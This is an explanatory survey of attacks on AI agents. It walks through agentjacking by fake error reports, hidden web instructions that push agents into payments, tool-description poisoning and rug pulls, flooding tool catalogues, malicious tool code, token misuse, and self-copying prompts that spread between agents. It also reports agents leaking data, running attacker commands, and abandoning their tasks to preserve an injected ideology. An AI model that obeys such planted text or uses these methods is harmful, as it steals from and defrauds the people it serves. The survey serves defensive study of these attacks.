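On 9 June 2026, Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, published an attack it named "agentjacking". The attack arrived through a tool that developers had connected on purpose, so they had less obvious reason to distrust it than an email from a stranger.

The tool was Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. A website needs a key to send reports to Sentry, and because the key sits in code that every visitor's browser downloads, anyone can copy it. Muncaster (2026), in *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, sets out what follows:

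1. The attacker copies a company's key and sends Sentry a report of an error that never happened.
2. The report includes a command, laid out to look like Sentry's own advice on how to resolve the error.
3. A developer at the company asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors.
4. The agent requests the errors from Sentry's MCP server and receives the fake one among them.
5. The agent runs the command on the developer's computer, with all the developer's privileges.

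From there an attacker could reach cloud passwords, private code and the systems that publish the company's software. The theft requires only two connections. Sentry brings in the untrusted content, and the command line provides both access to the private data and a way to send it out.

This was also a demonstration, but it was not confined to a laboratory. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes controlled testing in which more than 100 agents acted on the fake errors, with confirmed cases at real organisations. The code that ran at those companies was Tenet's own test code, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. Tenet reports a success rate of 85 per cent across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It also found 2,388 organisations with keys that an attacker could use,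 though an organisation is at risk from this attack only if one of its developers lets an agent read the reports and run commands.

The agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data, perhaps because they did not classify a report from Sentry as untrusted. The tool and its server were genuine, unlike tools that attackers build or alter, and only the text inside the report came from an attacker.

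The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet warned Sentry six days before publishing. Sentry agreed there was a problem but ruled out a fundamental fix, saying it was "technically not defensible". It did add a filter for one particular string of text, but this will not achieve much because an attacker can reword the report. Still, Sentry has a point, because an error report has to include text from outside the company, and a website can't keep a key secret in code that it gives to every visitor. The company that lets an agent run commands is better placed to prevent the damage.

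### Payment scams and browser agents

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two real attack campaigns that used live websites. As in the bearing example, both used search rankings to attract agents and hidden text to instruct them.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a site that posed as documentation for a software library. Its hidden text told coding agents to buy a worthless $3 licence key to clear an error, then led them through a cryptocurrency payment to the attacker. The site also tried to cheat human developers. SC Media adds that Zscaler linked the attacker to ten code repositories connected with similar sites, which asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market reports. Small sums suit this kind of fraud because a company is more likely to let an agent spend $3 without approval than $3,000.

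The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank site and rank it first. The immediate aim was a false recommendation, which an agent can make without access to private data or a payments tool. A user who trusted the recommendation would have visited the fake site.

Zscaler tested its own agent on both sites with 26 models. Four models made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. No model was fooled when it had the genuine site for comparison. A purchasing agent with a list of approved suppliers would have a similar advantage. The payments took place in a sandbox, so they show that the scam can work on some models,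 but not how much money it earned.

Researchers also demonstrated attacks on agents that work inside a web browser, where they can access the user's email, documents and accounts. One of these attacks, from July, involved no hidden text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Manifold Security used a second browser extension to forge a mouse click, which started one of the built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome and made it read the user's email and documents. The defect was in ordinary code that failed to check whether the click was real, and a programmer can fix it.

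In August the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks that hide instructions in content an agent reads. CTech reports that a malicious email led Claude in Chrome to extract Gmail data and share the user's Google Drive with an attacker. In Perplexity's Comet browser, a calendar invitation let the researchers reach local files and take over a password manager account.

### What criminals are doing

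Most instructions aimed at agents on the public web are not malicious. Google searched for them in pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Many of the matches were articles explaining prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove the false alarms. SecurityWeek reports that the remaining instructions included pranks, attempts to keep agents away, search-engine tricks, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks.

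The malicious pages were mostly crude. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google describing pages that contained commands to delete all the files on a user's machine. Google thought these commands were unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google probably missed the more skilful attacks, because it searched for known patterns and the EchoLeak email succeeded by not resembling one. Google also left out social media and had no access to private email, calendar invitations or error reports.

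Other companies have found more purposeful attempts. In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint identified ten sets of hidden instructions on live sites, whose aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* quotes a Forcepoint researcher who says that a browser assistant is low-risk if it can only summarise pages, but a much more attractive target if it can send email, run commands or make payments.

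Criminals have also begun to sell prompt injection tools. In July 2026 the email security company Proofpoint reported that members of closed criminal forums were developing, refining and advertising them (Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). Prices start at about $150 a month, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). The advertisements are evidence that sellers expect demand, but the tools may not work, since criminals also cheat each other.

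In a much larger crime, thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. Binance says they used fake job interviews and an internal AI tool (Cabral, 2026). It has since withdrawn credentials connected with the affected engineers. The theft is not a confirmed case of indirect prompt injection, because someone who holds an engineer's credentials may be able to give an internal tool orders directly, without hiding them in anything it reads.

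## Tools that are malicious or change after approval

In the Sentry attack, the tool was genuine and the attacker supplied only the error reports, but an attacker can also supply the tool itself. Suppose a supplier quotes for bearings in dollars, so someone in the purchasing department adds a free currency converter from a public catalogue. A dishonest developer has a different opportunity to attack when they publish the converter, when the department installs it, when the agent selects it, when the agent runs it, and when they later update it.

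### Publication and installation

Almost anyone can publish a tool. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) describes open catalogues, including the official MCP registry, that require little more than a free GitHub account or a cheap web domain. By default, these catalogues don't check who a publisher is, limit how many tools one publisher can add, or review a tool's contents before listing it. They typically act against a bad tool only after an agent has used it.

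Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer with the same privileges as the application that starts them, so a malicious one can do harm without involving the agent. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. On Windows, before the agent made any tool calls, they launched a program that stole data and another that hijacked the clipboard. Arghire's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports a similar case from the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. The extension gathered information about the computer and tried to open a tunnel that would let the attacker in.

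Some applications can install a local server with one click. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires them to show the user the full command and get approval before running it. This lets the user spot a command that obviously copies private keys, but a command that installs a malicious package looks just like one that installs a legitimate package.

### Instructions in a tool's description

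An agent decides which tool to call by reading descriptions that the tools' developers wrote. An attacker can put instructions for the agent in a description, an attack that Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named tool poisoning. The model reads the description whenever the host includes it in the context, even if the model never calls the tool.

In *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the security company Invariant Labs connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp server, which could read and send messages, and to one of the company's own servers, which offered a random fact of the day.

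1. The user installs the fact tool and approves it. Its description mentions only random facts.
2. The second time the server starts, it supplies a different description. The application doesn't tell the user about the change.
3. The new description tells the agent to send all WhatsApp messages through a proxy number and to include the recent chat history as verification. The number belongs to the attacker.
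4. The user asks the agent to send a message. The agent calls the genuine WhatsApp tool with the attacker's number and adds the chat history from its context.

The application asked the user to confirm the message, but it showed the recipient only as a phone number, which few people would recognise as wrong. The message seemed to contain only a short greeting because the stolen history was further along the same line, out of view unless the user scrolled right.

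The agent never called the fact tool, so running that tool's code in a sandbox would have made no difference. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, because the attacker was the recipient. MCP kept the two servers apart as intended, and the malicious server never saw the conversation. Its tool description alone changed how the agent used the other server. A poisoned currency converter could do the same to the procurement agent if its description included a rule that all dollar payments must go through a particular clearing account.

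Invariant Labs calls it a "rug pull" when a tool changes after a user approves it. An attacker can keep the tool harmless while a cautious user is checking it, then make it malicious for only a few hours or only for certain users. A poisoned tool description can also stay the same but take effect only after a trigger, so a tester who never set off the trigger would see nothing wrong. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one containing an instruction for the model to forward the whole conversation once the user types a common phrase such as "thank you".

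Invariant Labs also tried the WhatsApp attack without a malicious server, by sending the user a message containing the instructions. The original wording failed, but the agent leaked the user's contacts once the researchers disguised the text as part of the tool's own output. They suggest that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. If so, a poisoned description is more dangerous than the same words on a web page.

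### Crowding out honest tools

An agent with thousands of available tools sees only the few that a search step picks out. The search usually turns the request and every tool description into vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. If q is the request's vector and t is a tool's, both of length 1, then

distance = 1 − q·t

and the agent sees the k tools with the smallest distances. An attacker who gets k tools closer to the request than the nearest honest tool fills the whole list.

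Jawad and Brunel built an attack that does this for many requests at once. They had a language model write tool descriptions to suit random groups of likely requests, then kept the ones that together covered the most requests. They had no access to the search system they were attacking, so they used another model to estimate the distances. On ToolBench, a large catalogue of tools, the attack succeeded on up to 95 per cent of requests when the attacker's tools made up about 1 per cent of the catalogue.

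A model that is good at spotting suspicious tools can't fix this, because the legitimate tools never enter its context. At best it can decline to use any tool, and then the task may fail. The experiment measured lost service rather than theft because its tools did nothing when called, but a real attacker could add harmful code.

The attacker needs to know roughly what users will ask and may have to publish hundreds of tools. Jawad and Brunel left out catalogues that a company vets itself, where the attacker would first have to take over a trusted publisher. The procurement agent has so few tools that all their descriptions fit in its context, so it doesn't run a search that an attacker could flood with malicious tools.

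### Harmful code inside a tool

A tool with an honest description can still contain malicious code. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how easily an attacker could produce such code and listed 13 harmful things it could do. Five break confidentiality, for example by sending the agent's stored memory to an attacker. Four corrupt or delete data or download further malicious code, and four make the system slow or unusable, for example by encrypting files.

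A tool that runs on the user's computer automatically receives only the arguments that the agent passes to it, not the conversation. But it inherits the agent's access to files, which often include saved memories, company documents and passwords. Ordinary malware often has to exploit a flaw to get this access, whereas the agent runs a malicious tool's code as a normal part of its work.

Hu and colleagues had language models write the tools. A separate program checked that each tool carried out the intended behavior and differed enough from earlier ones, and sent failures back for another attempt. A working tool cost 1.3 cents with GPT-4o and 3.3 cents with Claude Opus 4.6. Both models wrote these tools despite their safety training. The researchers made 1,300 purely malicious tools, 100 for each behavior, which would cost about $43 even at the higher price. They also hid malicious functions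 in 5,727 real tools from public catalogues without removing the tools' advertised functions.

They then tested general malware detectors, source-code analysers and three scanners made for agent tools. These existing methods missed many malicious tools and raised many false alarms. One likely reason is that legitimate tools also read files, use passwords and contact other computers, so a scanner has to work out whether the user would have wanted a particular data transfer.

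False alarms matter a great deal when most tools are harmless. Suppose a catalogue has 20,000 tools, of which 200 are malicious, and a scanner catches 80 per cent of those but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. It flags 160 malicious tools and 1,980 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 13 is a real threat, and it misses 40 malicious tools. A scanner also can't read the code of a tool that runs on its developer's own servers.

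*MalTool* shows that malicious tools are cheap to make and hard to detect. It doesn't measure how many users would install one.

### Updates and the MemTensor compromise

In September 2026, attackers compromised MemOS, open-source software that people were already using to give agents a long-term memory. They changed two packages, one of them a plugin for the OpenClaw agent, to steal developers' passwords and keys (Zanki, 2026, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*).

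According to ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), the attackers exploited MemTensor's automated release process to get its publishing tokens, then released malicious package versions under its name. In the OpenClaw plugin, the malware ran when the agent's gateway started or when the agent recalled a memory. It looked for cloud keys, code repository credentials and tokens for publishing other packages.

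Most of this is an ordinary software supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts a component that other programs depend on. Stealing a publisher's credentials, releasing a bad update and collecting more publishing credentials are familiar steps. Users can apply the usual remedies of removing the bad version and replacing every key it could have read. The main difference was that the agent's own activity could trigger the malware, which also received the text of the user's prompt.

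Tool poisoning differs more from the older attacks. A corrupted library has to run code to cause harm, so programmers can look for that code. The fact-of-the-day tool needed only a paragraph of English, which conventional malware scanners aren't designed to examine.

The usual precaution against bad updates is pinning, which means fixing a component at a version that someone has checked, but it is easy to do incompletely. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports tests by the security company Corelight in which pinned MCP servers silently fetched new versions of components they depended on. Users cannot pin a tool that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can change the code at any time.

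Attackers can attract their own users instead of stealing a publisher's account. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills, which are packages of instructions for agents, and later added code that stole credentials. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads, though that isn't the number of victims, because one user can download a skill many times and the early copies were harmless.

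### How seven clients handled poisoned tools

The application that hosts the agent could catch some of these attacks. In November 2025 researchers at the New York Institute of Technology connected each of seven such applications, which they call MCP clients, to a malicious server and made harmless requests. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) reports the results of four attacks. In one, a tool for adding two numbers told the agent to read private files first and pass their contents along as a side note. The other tools tried to record all the user's activity, disguise a link to an attacker's site, or have the agent download and run a script.

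| Client | Read private files | Record activity | Disguise a link | Run a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

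"Partial" means the attack ran with warnings or limits. Cursor failed all four tests. In the first test, it passed on the private files while the user saw only a request to add numbers.

Huang and colleagues rank Claude Desktop and Cline as the most secure. Cline's ranking is hard to justify, because it ran the downloaded script, which could give an outsider control of the whole computer. However, Cline and Cursor ran the script when "explicitly instructed", so the poisoned description may not have been enough without prompting from the user. Both rejected web addresses that looked obviously hostile, but an attacker can avoid that check by registering a harmless-looking one.

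The clients that resisted did so mostly because the model refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to read the private files in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue, and model refusals also stopped the script in four clients. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, where the attack could not create a disguised link. Continue created the link but showed the real address when the user hovered over it. Five of the seven clients gave tool descriptions to the model without checking them, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, checked them only partly.

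A companion article, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), concludes that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. It states that every client except Gemini CLI ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the first paper's list of test set-ups shows Cursor choosing among several models by default, Langflow using Claude Opus 4, and Cline also using a Grok model. Cursor may have failed because of its design, its model or both. The results are also single verdicts on 2025 versions of the clients, so they are little evidence of which client is safest now.

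The companion article also cites an older benchmark, MCPTox, with 1,312 test cases based on 45 real servers. Attacks succeeded up to 72.8 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. The later Sonnet 4.5 refused several attacks in the client tests, which is consistent with the models improving, though the attacks were different. A company that relies on such refusals should repeat the tests whenever it changes models.

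### What a token allows

An agent that follows a poisoned description can still use only the access it has. MCP bases its authorisation on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program use someone's account without learning the password. To connect the company's email, the client sends an employee's browser to the email provider's authorisation server. The employee logs in and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The client receives a short code, exchanges it for an access token, and attaches the token to every later request. Whoever holds the token can usually do anything its scopes permit.

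A broad token makes any theft worse. If the procurement agent only needs to read contracts but its token also covers payments and email, a thief gets access to all three, and the company can't cancel the token without stopping all three. *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with few scopes and adding others when a task needs them. But when a server doesn't specify which scopes a request requires, the client falls back on requesting every scope the server lists. A careless server developer can therefore cause broad tokens to be issued unless the employee or the authorisation server cuts the list down.

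If the payments service accepts tokens issued for the contracts server, anyone who breaks into the contracts server can make payments. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires each server to reject tokens issued for another service and forbids it to pass a client's token on to the next service. Passing tokens on can also make logs show the wrong program as the source of a request.

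An intermediary server can become a confused deputy even if it shares no tokens. Suppose it connects many clients to an email provider under a single identity, and the provider has a record that an employee already approved that identity. An attacker registers a new client with the intermediary and sends the employee a link. When the employee clicks it, the provider skips the approval screen because of the earlier approval, and the attacker's client receives the code it needs to get a token. To prevent this, the specification has the intermediary ask for the employee's consent separately for each client.

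Requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the server. The specification recommends short-lived tokens so that a thief has less time to use one. This works well for a token that leaked in an old log, but malware like the MemTensor implant might steal the replacement from the same computer.

Some connectors don't check for credentials. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026) records a flaw in a WhatsApp MCP server whose local interface let other programs on the computer send messages and take files without logging in. The developers fixed it in version 0.2.1.

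Sound token rules would not have stopped the fact-of-the-day attack. The agent had permission to send WhatsApp messages, and the WhatsApp server had no way to detect that the instruction came from another tool's description.

### What the July 2026 revision leaves to developers

MCP's July 2026 revision replaced hidden sessions with identifiers, called handles, that the model copies from one call to the next. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that an attacker who uses prompt injection to plant or read a handle has a valid credential. Backslash Security had warned of this danger, which it calls handle hijacking, before the final version was published.

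The claim doesn't hold for servers that follow the official guidance, under which a handle alone doesn't count as proof of identity. But the guidance only recommends that servers tie each handle to the user who received it, so a server could confirm that a caller is a customer and still open another customer's half-filled order. An attacker would need both an account and the handle to exploit this.

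Kale's warning applies fully to servers without logins, because they have no user to tie a handle to. MCP doesn't require authentication by default, and Kale cites an April 2026 scan that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet. That count alone doesn't show how many of them lacked logins or held anything worth stealing.

Kale, like SecurityWeek, sees the revision as moving enforcement to developers. But Nwodo and Garg (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, point out that the old session did not always establish a user's identity or permissions. Developers who relied on the session must now write the missing check, but little changes for those who already checked every request. Even a perfect check won't stop a misled agent from using the wrong one of its own user's handles, because the request still comes from the right user.

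In some places the revision made the protocol itself stricter. According to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026), clients must not reuse credentials issued by one authorisation server with another. If an authorisation server's response includes its name, the client must check that name before redeeming a code. This prevents the client from being tricked into sending a legitimate server's code to an attacker's server. But authorisation servers are only advised to include their names, and the check gives no protection if the legitimate server's response omits its name.

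The revision does less about tools that change after approval. Clients receive notices of changed tool lists only if they ask for them, and a malicious server can choose not to send any. Each server also suggests how long clients may keep using a saved copy of its list. According to the 2025 specification, in a copy kept by Glama (2025), MCP can't enforce its security principles at the protocol level. The host's developer can still have the host save the descriptions a user approved and ask the user again if any change. This would have revealed the new WhatsApp instructions before the agent read them.

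## Attacks that pass from one agent to another

A host can compare a tool's description with the version a user approved, but it can't check another agent's messages this way because the agent writes a new one each time.

Suppose the procurement agent again uses subagents to read suppliers' pages, and one subagent opens the fraudster's page with its hidden demand for a €480 deposit. The subagent can't pay because it has no payments tool. But it may report that the supplier requires a refundable deposit before quoting, and include the account number. The orchestrator, which has a payments tool, would then read the demand in a report from the company's own software.

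The subagent has passed the demand to the orchestrator, which has more privileges. It has also reworded the demand, so a filter that looks for suspicious passages on web pages may miss it. The orchestrator has some reason to trust the report, because it started the subagent to use its findings. Honest mistakes pass between agents in the same way, but an attacker can choose the wording and the target.

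*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that a compromised agent relays the attacker's instructions through its normal messages. The attacker therefore doesn't have to break into the channel between the agents. An agent can be compromised with its software intact, because it only has to act on the attacker's text.

### Whether models obey other agents

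Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether a model would run malware more readily for another agent than for a person. They used 18 models released up to July 2025 and delivered the malicious command in three ways: a user typed it, the agent found it as invisible white text in a document, or one agent found it in a document and asked a second agent, which had a command line, to run it.

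Of the 18 models, 17 ran the malware when the user asked, 15 ran it when the command was in a document, and all 18 ran it when another agent asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 refused the command in the document, and Llama 4 also refused the user.

The scoring may hide differences between the models. Each model faced six versions of the prompt up to three times each, and one success in up to 18 runs was enough to count it as vulnerable. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) quotes much lower figures for the same study: 41.2 per cent of models were vulnerable when the request came from the user, 52.9 per cent when it came from a document and 82.4 per cent when it came from another agent. These figures match 7, 9 and 14 of 17 models and probably come from an earlier version of the study. The request from another agent worked best in both sets of figures, but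 it is uncertain by how much.

Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the result to trust between agents. Another explanation is that the second agent's only job was to carry out the instructions it received, so it might have run a command from anyone. The risk to a company is similar either way, since many subagents have this job.

Dividing a task among agents can also make them less likely to refuse harmful requests from the user. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 harmful tasks to carry out in a web browser. Working alone, it completed 10 per cent of them. When it worked as an orchestrator with two, three or four specialists, each limited to actions such as clicking or filling in forms, the team completed 38, 27 and 31 per cent respectively. The specialised teams also completed one or two more of 42 harmless tasks than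 the single agent, so a company that compared only performance on harmless tasks would have picked one of the less safe designs.

Most of the drop in refusals happened at the planning stage, before any specialist was involved, so it wasn't mainly because a specialist told to click a button can't see what the click is for. At that stage, GPT-4o refused 75 per cent of the tasks when it worked alone and only 40 to 45 per cent when it had specialists to direct, although it read the whole request in both cases. With a single general-purpose executor instead of specialists, it refused 82 to 94 per cent, so having an orchestrator didn't in itself make the system less safe.

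The specialists did more to stop harm when the tasks involved writing malicious code, refusing 32 to 39 per cent of tasks after the orchestrator had accepted them. The teams still completed 17.5 to 25.6 per cent, while a single agent completed 9.4 per cent. On desktop tasks, the teams with specialists completed two to four of 44 and the single agent completed two. These numbers are too small to compare.

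### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies describes a hypothetical attack on a procurement system. An organisation uses agents to approve purchases and write to vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions.

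An attacker then compromises a tool in the agent's workflow that the organisation considered low-risk. The attacker can now use all the agent's privileges and, with carefully written requests, make it change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. These actions trigger no alerts and the audit logs look legitimate, so the organisation takes longer to discover the fraud.

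The tool might be the currency converter from the public catalogue. It has no access to the bank, but along with an exchange rate it could return a note that Harrow has changed its account number. If the agent acts on the note, the log might read:

```text
10:42  agent=procurement  action=update_bank_details  supplier=Harrow  permitted=yes
10:43  agent=procurement  action=approve_payment      amount=EUR 620   permitted=yes
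```

Both entries are accurate. The procurement agent took these actions with its own credentials and had permission to take them. The log records who acted and whether they had permission, but not whose text led to the action, so it would look the same if Harrow really had changed banks. An investigator would need the agent's context from 10:42, including the converter's result, to find out whose text it was.

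If a separate payments agent makes the transfer, the attacker has a second confused deputy. The payments agent can verify that the request came from the procurement agent and that the procurement agent is allowed to request payments, but it can't see the converter's note. Its log will show a valid request from a trusted agent, so the investigator has to piece together several logs that each look normal.

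The attack can also move between protocols, which the security specialist Syed Anas Mohiuddin calls "protocol pivoting", as reported by Antipov (2026) in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*. An instruction arrives through one protocol, for example in a message between agents, and reaches an MCP server that holds passwords or can contact internal services. The server may check the request less strictly than outside input because a trusted component sent it.

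### Impersonating an agent

An attacker can also pretend to be a trusted agent. Agents usually prove their identity to each other with secret keys or tokens. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal these when organisations never change them, share them among agents or protect them poorly. If four agents share a key, a thief who gets it from the least protected one can pose as any of the four, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them really sent a message.

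An attacker can sometimes impersonate a trusted agent without stealing anything. If a message has a field that names its sender, anyone can write the trusted agent's name there, and the receiving software will be fooled if it doesn't check the name against a key. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes attackers who alter such fields because dashboards and protocols treat the fields as authoritative.

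An attacker who can intercept messages could change only the bank account in Harrow's genuine quotation. They could also record a valid payment request and resend it, so that the company pays twice. Connections that encrypt messages and authenticate both sides make it much harder to alter a message on the way. These connections don't help if the attacker has stolen a key or compromised the sender, because authentication then succeeds.

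The attacker could also set up a new agent with a name close to Harrow's on a web domain they own. The agencies call this "squatting". Even a signed A2A card wouldn't expose the fake agent, because the attacker did issue that card. The buyer's software would have to already know which domain belongs to Harrow.

### Instructions that copy themselves

An ordinary injected instruction affects only the agents that read the original page or email. If the instruction also tells agents to copy it into their outgoing messages, every agent that obeys becomes a new source. The instruction then spreads much like a computer worm, but through the messages agents write rather than by exploiting software.

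The first demonstrations date from 2024. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), Morris II showed that self-copying prompts could spread through applications built on language models. *Prompt Infection* (2024) tested instructions passed directly between agents and found that self-copying instructions outperformed ordinary ones in most scenarios, though mainly in simple systems. In a simulation from the same period, one malicious image spread to more than a million agents.

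Agents now often keep files that they reload at the start of each session, so an instruction saved in one can survive after the software clears the agent's context. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a self-copying attack on OpenClaw, a popular agent that works this way. The researchers tested the unmodified software in a controlled testbed, using three entry routes, three kinds of harmful instruction and five models. The attack succeeded in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials.

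In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined what makes such instructions spread when agents pass them on in ordinary conversation. They had a language model rewrite candidate texts over many generations and kept the ones that spread best.

In one experiment, six agents shared a programming project. The researchers put an ideology and a drive to spread it into one agent's standing instructions, and that agent could only send messages. They counted the ideology as having spread to another agent only if that agent's final memory file clearly promoted it. A love of whales spread to more models than harmful ideas did. Belief in AI supremacy over humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash or DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some Gemini agents stopped their assigned work and wrote scripts to keep the ideology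 in place.

The other experiment resembled a large network of strangers. Two agents met, exchanged messages and then lost their context, and any newly infected agent went on to meet others. Each text told agents to spread the message and to take one of four actions: advertise a cryptocurrency, secretly change how a program labelled saved code, delete a user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. For all four actions, the researchers found texts that spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They failed to find one that made Haiku agents leak secrets.

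Agents often ruined the message by paraphrasing it. After several agents had passed it on, a text about American dominance of technology had become advice about the type of computer the agents ran on. The most successful texts included an instruction for each agent to copy them word for word.

Stronger models weren't always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never spread the texts and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely did, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Agents with work to do spread the texts less, mostly because the work diverted them from passing the texts on.

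A paragraph warning agents about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all infections, even when the researchers evolved new texts to get past it. Warned agents sometimes persuaded their infected partner to delete the self-spreading text. The search for new texts was fairly simple, though, and a determined attacker might find a more effective one.

OpenAI has since used GPT-Red, its automated attacker, to find self-copying instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied the instructions into their own emails and files. This happened in simulations, and OpenAI saw no effects outside them.

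### When an attack keeps spreading

An attack keeps growing only if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. Let k be the number of uncompromised agents that a compromised agent contacts before someone cleans it up, and p the probability that each contact succeeds. The average number of new victims per compromised agent is

R = k·p

and the attack grows while R is above 1, which is the same as saying that k is above 1/p.

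Suppose each compromised agent contacts eight others, and one contact in five succeeds. Each compromised agent then compromises an average of 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 others, so R is 1.6. Starting from one agent, the attack compromises an average of 1.6 more in the first round, 2.56 in the second and about 10 in the fifth, bringing the total to roughly 26. If the company halves the contacts per agent to four, R falls to 0.8, and the attack dies out after reaching an average of five agents, including the first.

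These figures are averages, so even with R at 1.6, about 30 per cent of attacks that start with one agent would die out by chance. Growth slows once most of an agent's contacts are compromised. An attack with R below 1 can still be costly if one of its few victims can make payments.

In Papadopoulos and colleagues' results, p depended heavily on where an infected agent had saved the text. An agent that had saved it in the file that became part of its standing instructions infected its next partner 55 per cent of the time, so two contacts per agent were enough for the attack to grow. An agent that had saved it in another file succeeded only 17 per cent of the time, mostly because it didn't try to pass the text on after waking, so an attack would need about six contacts per agent to grow. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions should therefore slow this kind of attack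 considerably.

The way agents are connected affects how many others an infected agent can contact and the route an attack must take to a valuable target. In the programming experiment, the first agent could normally message all five others. In a second arrangement, it could message only one, which could then message the other four. If every contact succeeded half the time, the first agent would directly infect an average of 2.5 others in the open arrangement, while the restricted arrangement would produce an average of 1.5 infections over two steps. In the experiment, few infections got past the second step, partly because the researchers had developed the texts for the open arrangement.

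A long chain of agents protects the last one from a malicious instruction only if agents along the way sometimes fail to pass it on. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) includes a chain of seven agents, with six handovers, in which the first agent reads outside content and the last can take privileged actions. If each handover passes on the instruction 90 per cent of the time, it reaches the last agent in 53 per cent of cases. At 98 per cent, that rises to 89 per cent.

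The shape of a team of agents is, by itself, a poor guide to its safety. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) measured attacks in six software frameworks for building such teams. In five of them, the attacks eventually succeeded 94 to 99.7 per cent of the time, whether the agents formed a chain, a star around a central agent, or a mesh in which all could communicate. In the sixth, CrewAI, which was a star, the rate was 42.2 per cent, but LangGraph, also a star, had the joint highest rate. Each framework had only one shape, and these two had the same one, so the difference between them must come at least partly from something else, such as how the software passes messages.

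The effect of an attack also depends on which agent makes the final decision. In the five-agent networks of *Corrupting Ties* (2026), the central agent decides in a star, the last agent decides in a chain, and the more densely connected networks take a majority vote. An attacker who controls the central agent of a star controls the decision. To control a vote, the attacker needs three of the five agents, but one compromised agent in a mesh can try to influence more of the others.

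Shared memory can spread an attack between agents that never exchange messages. If one agent writes a poisoned note there, every agent that later reads the memory receives it. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) points out that this makes an attack much harder to undo. Switching off the agent that wrote the note doesn't remove the note, and other agents may already have acted on it.

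### Agents that make contact unasked

An attacker may not need to reach an agent if the agent seeks out other agents itself. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on unrequested communication between agents. The tests in that section draw on OpenAI's report about a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

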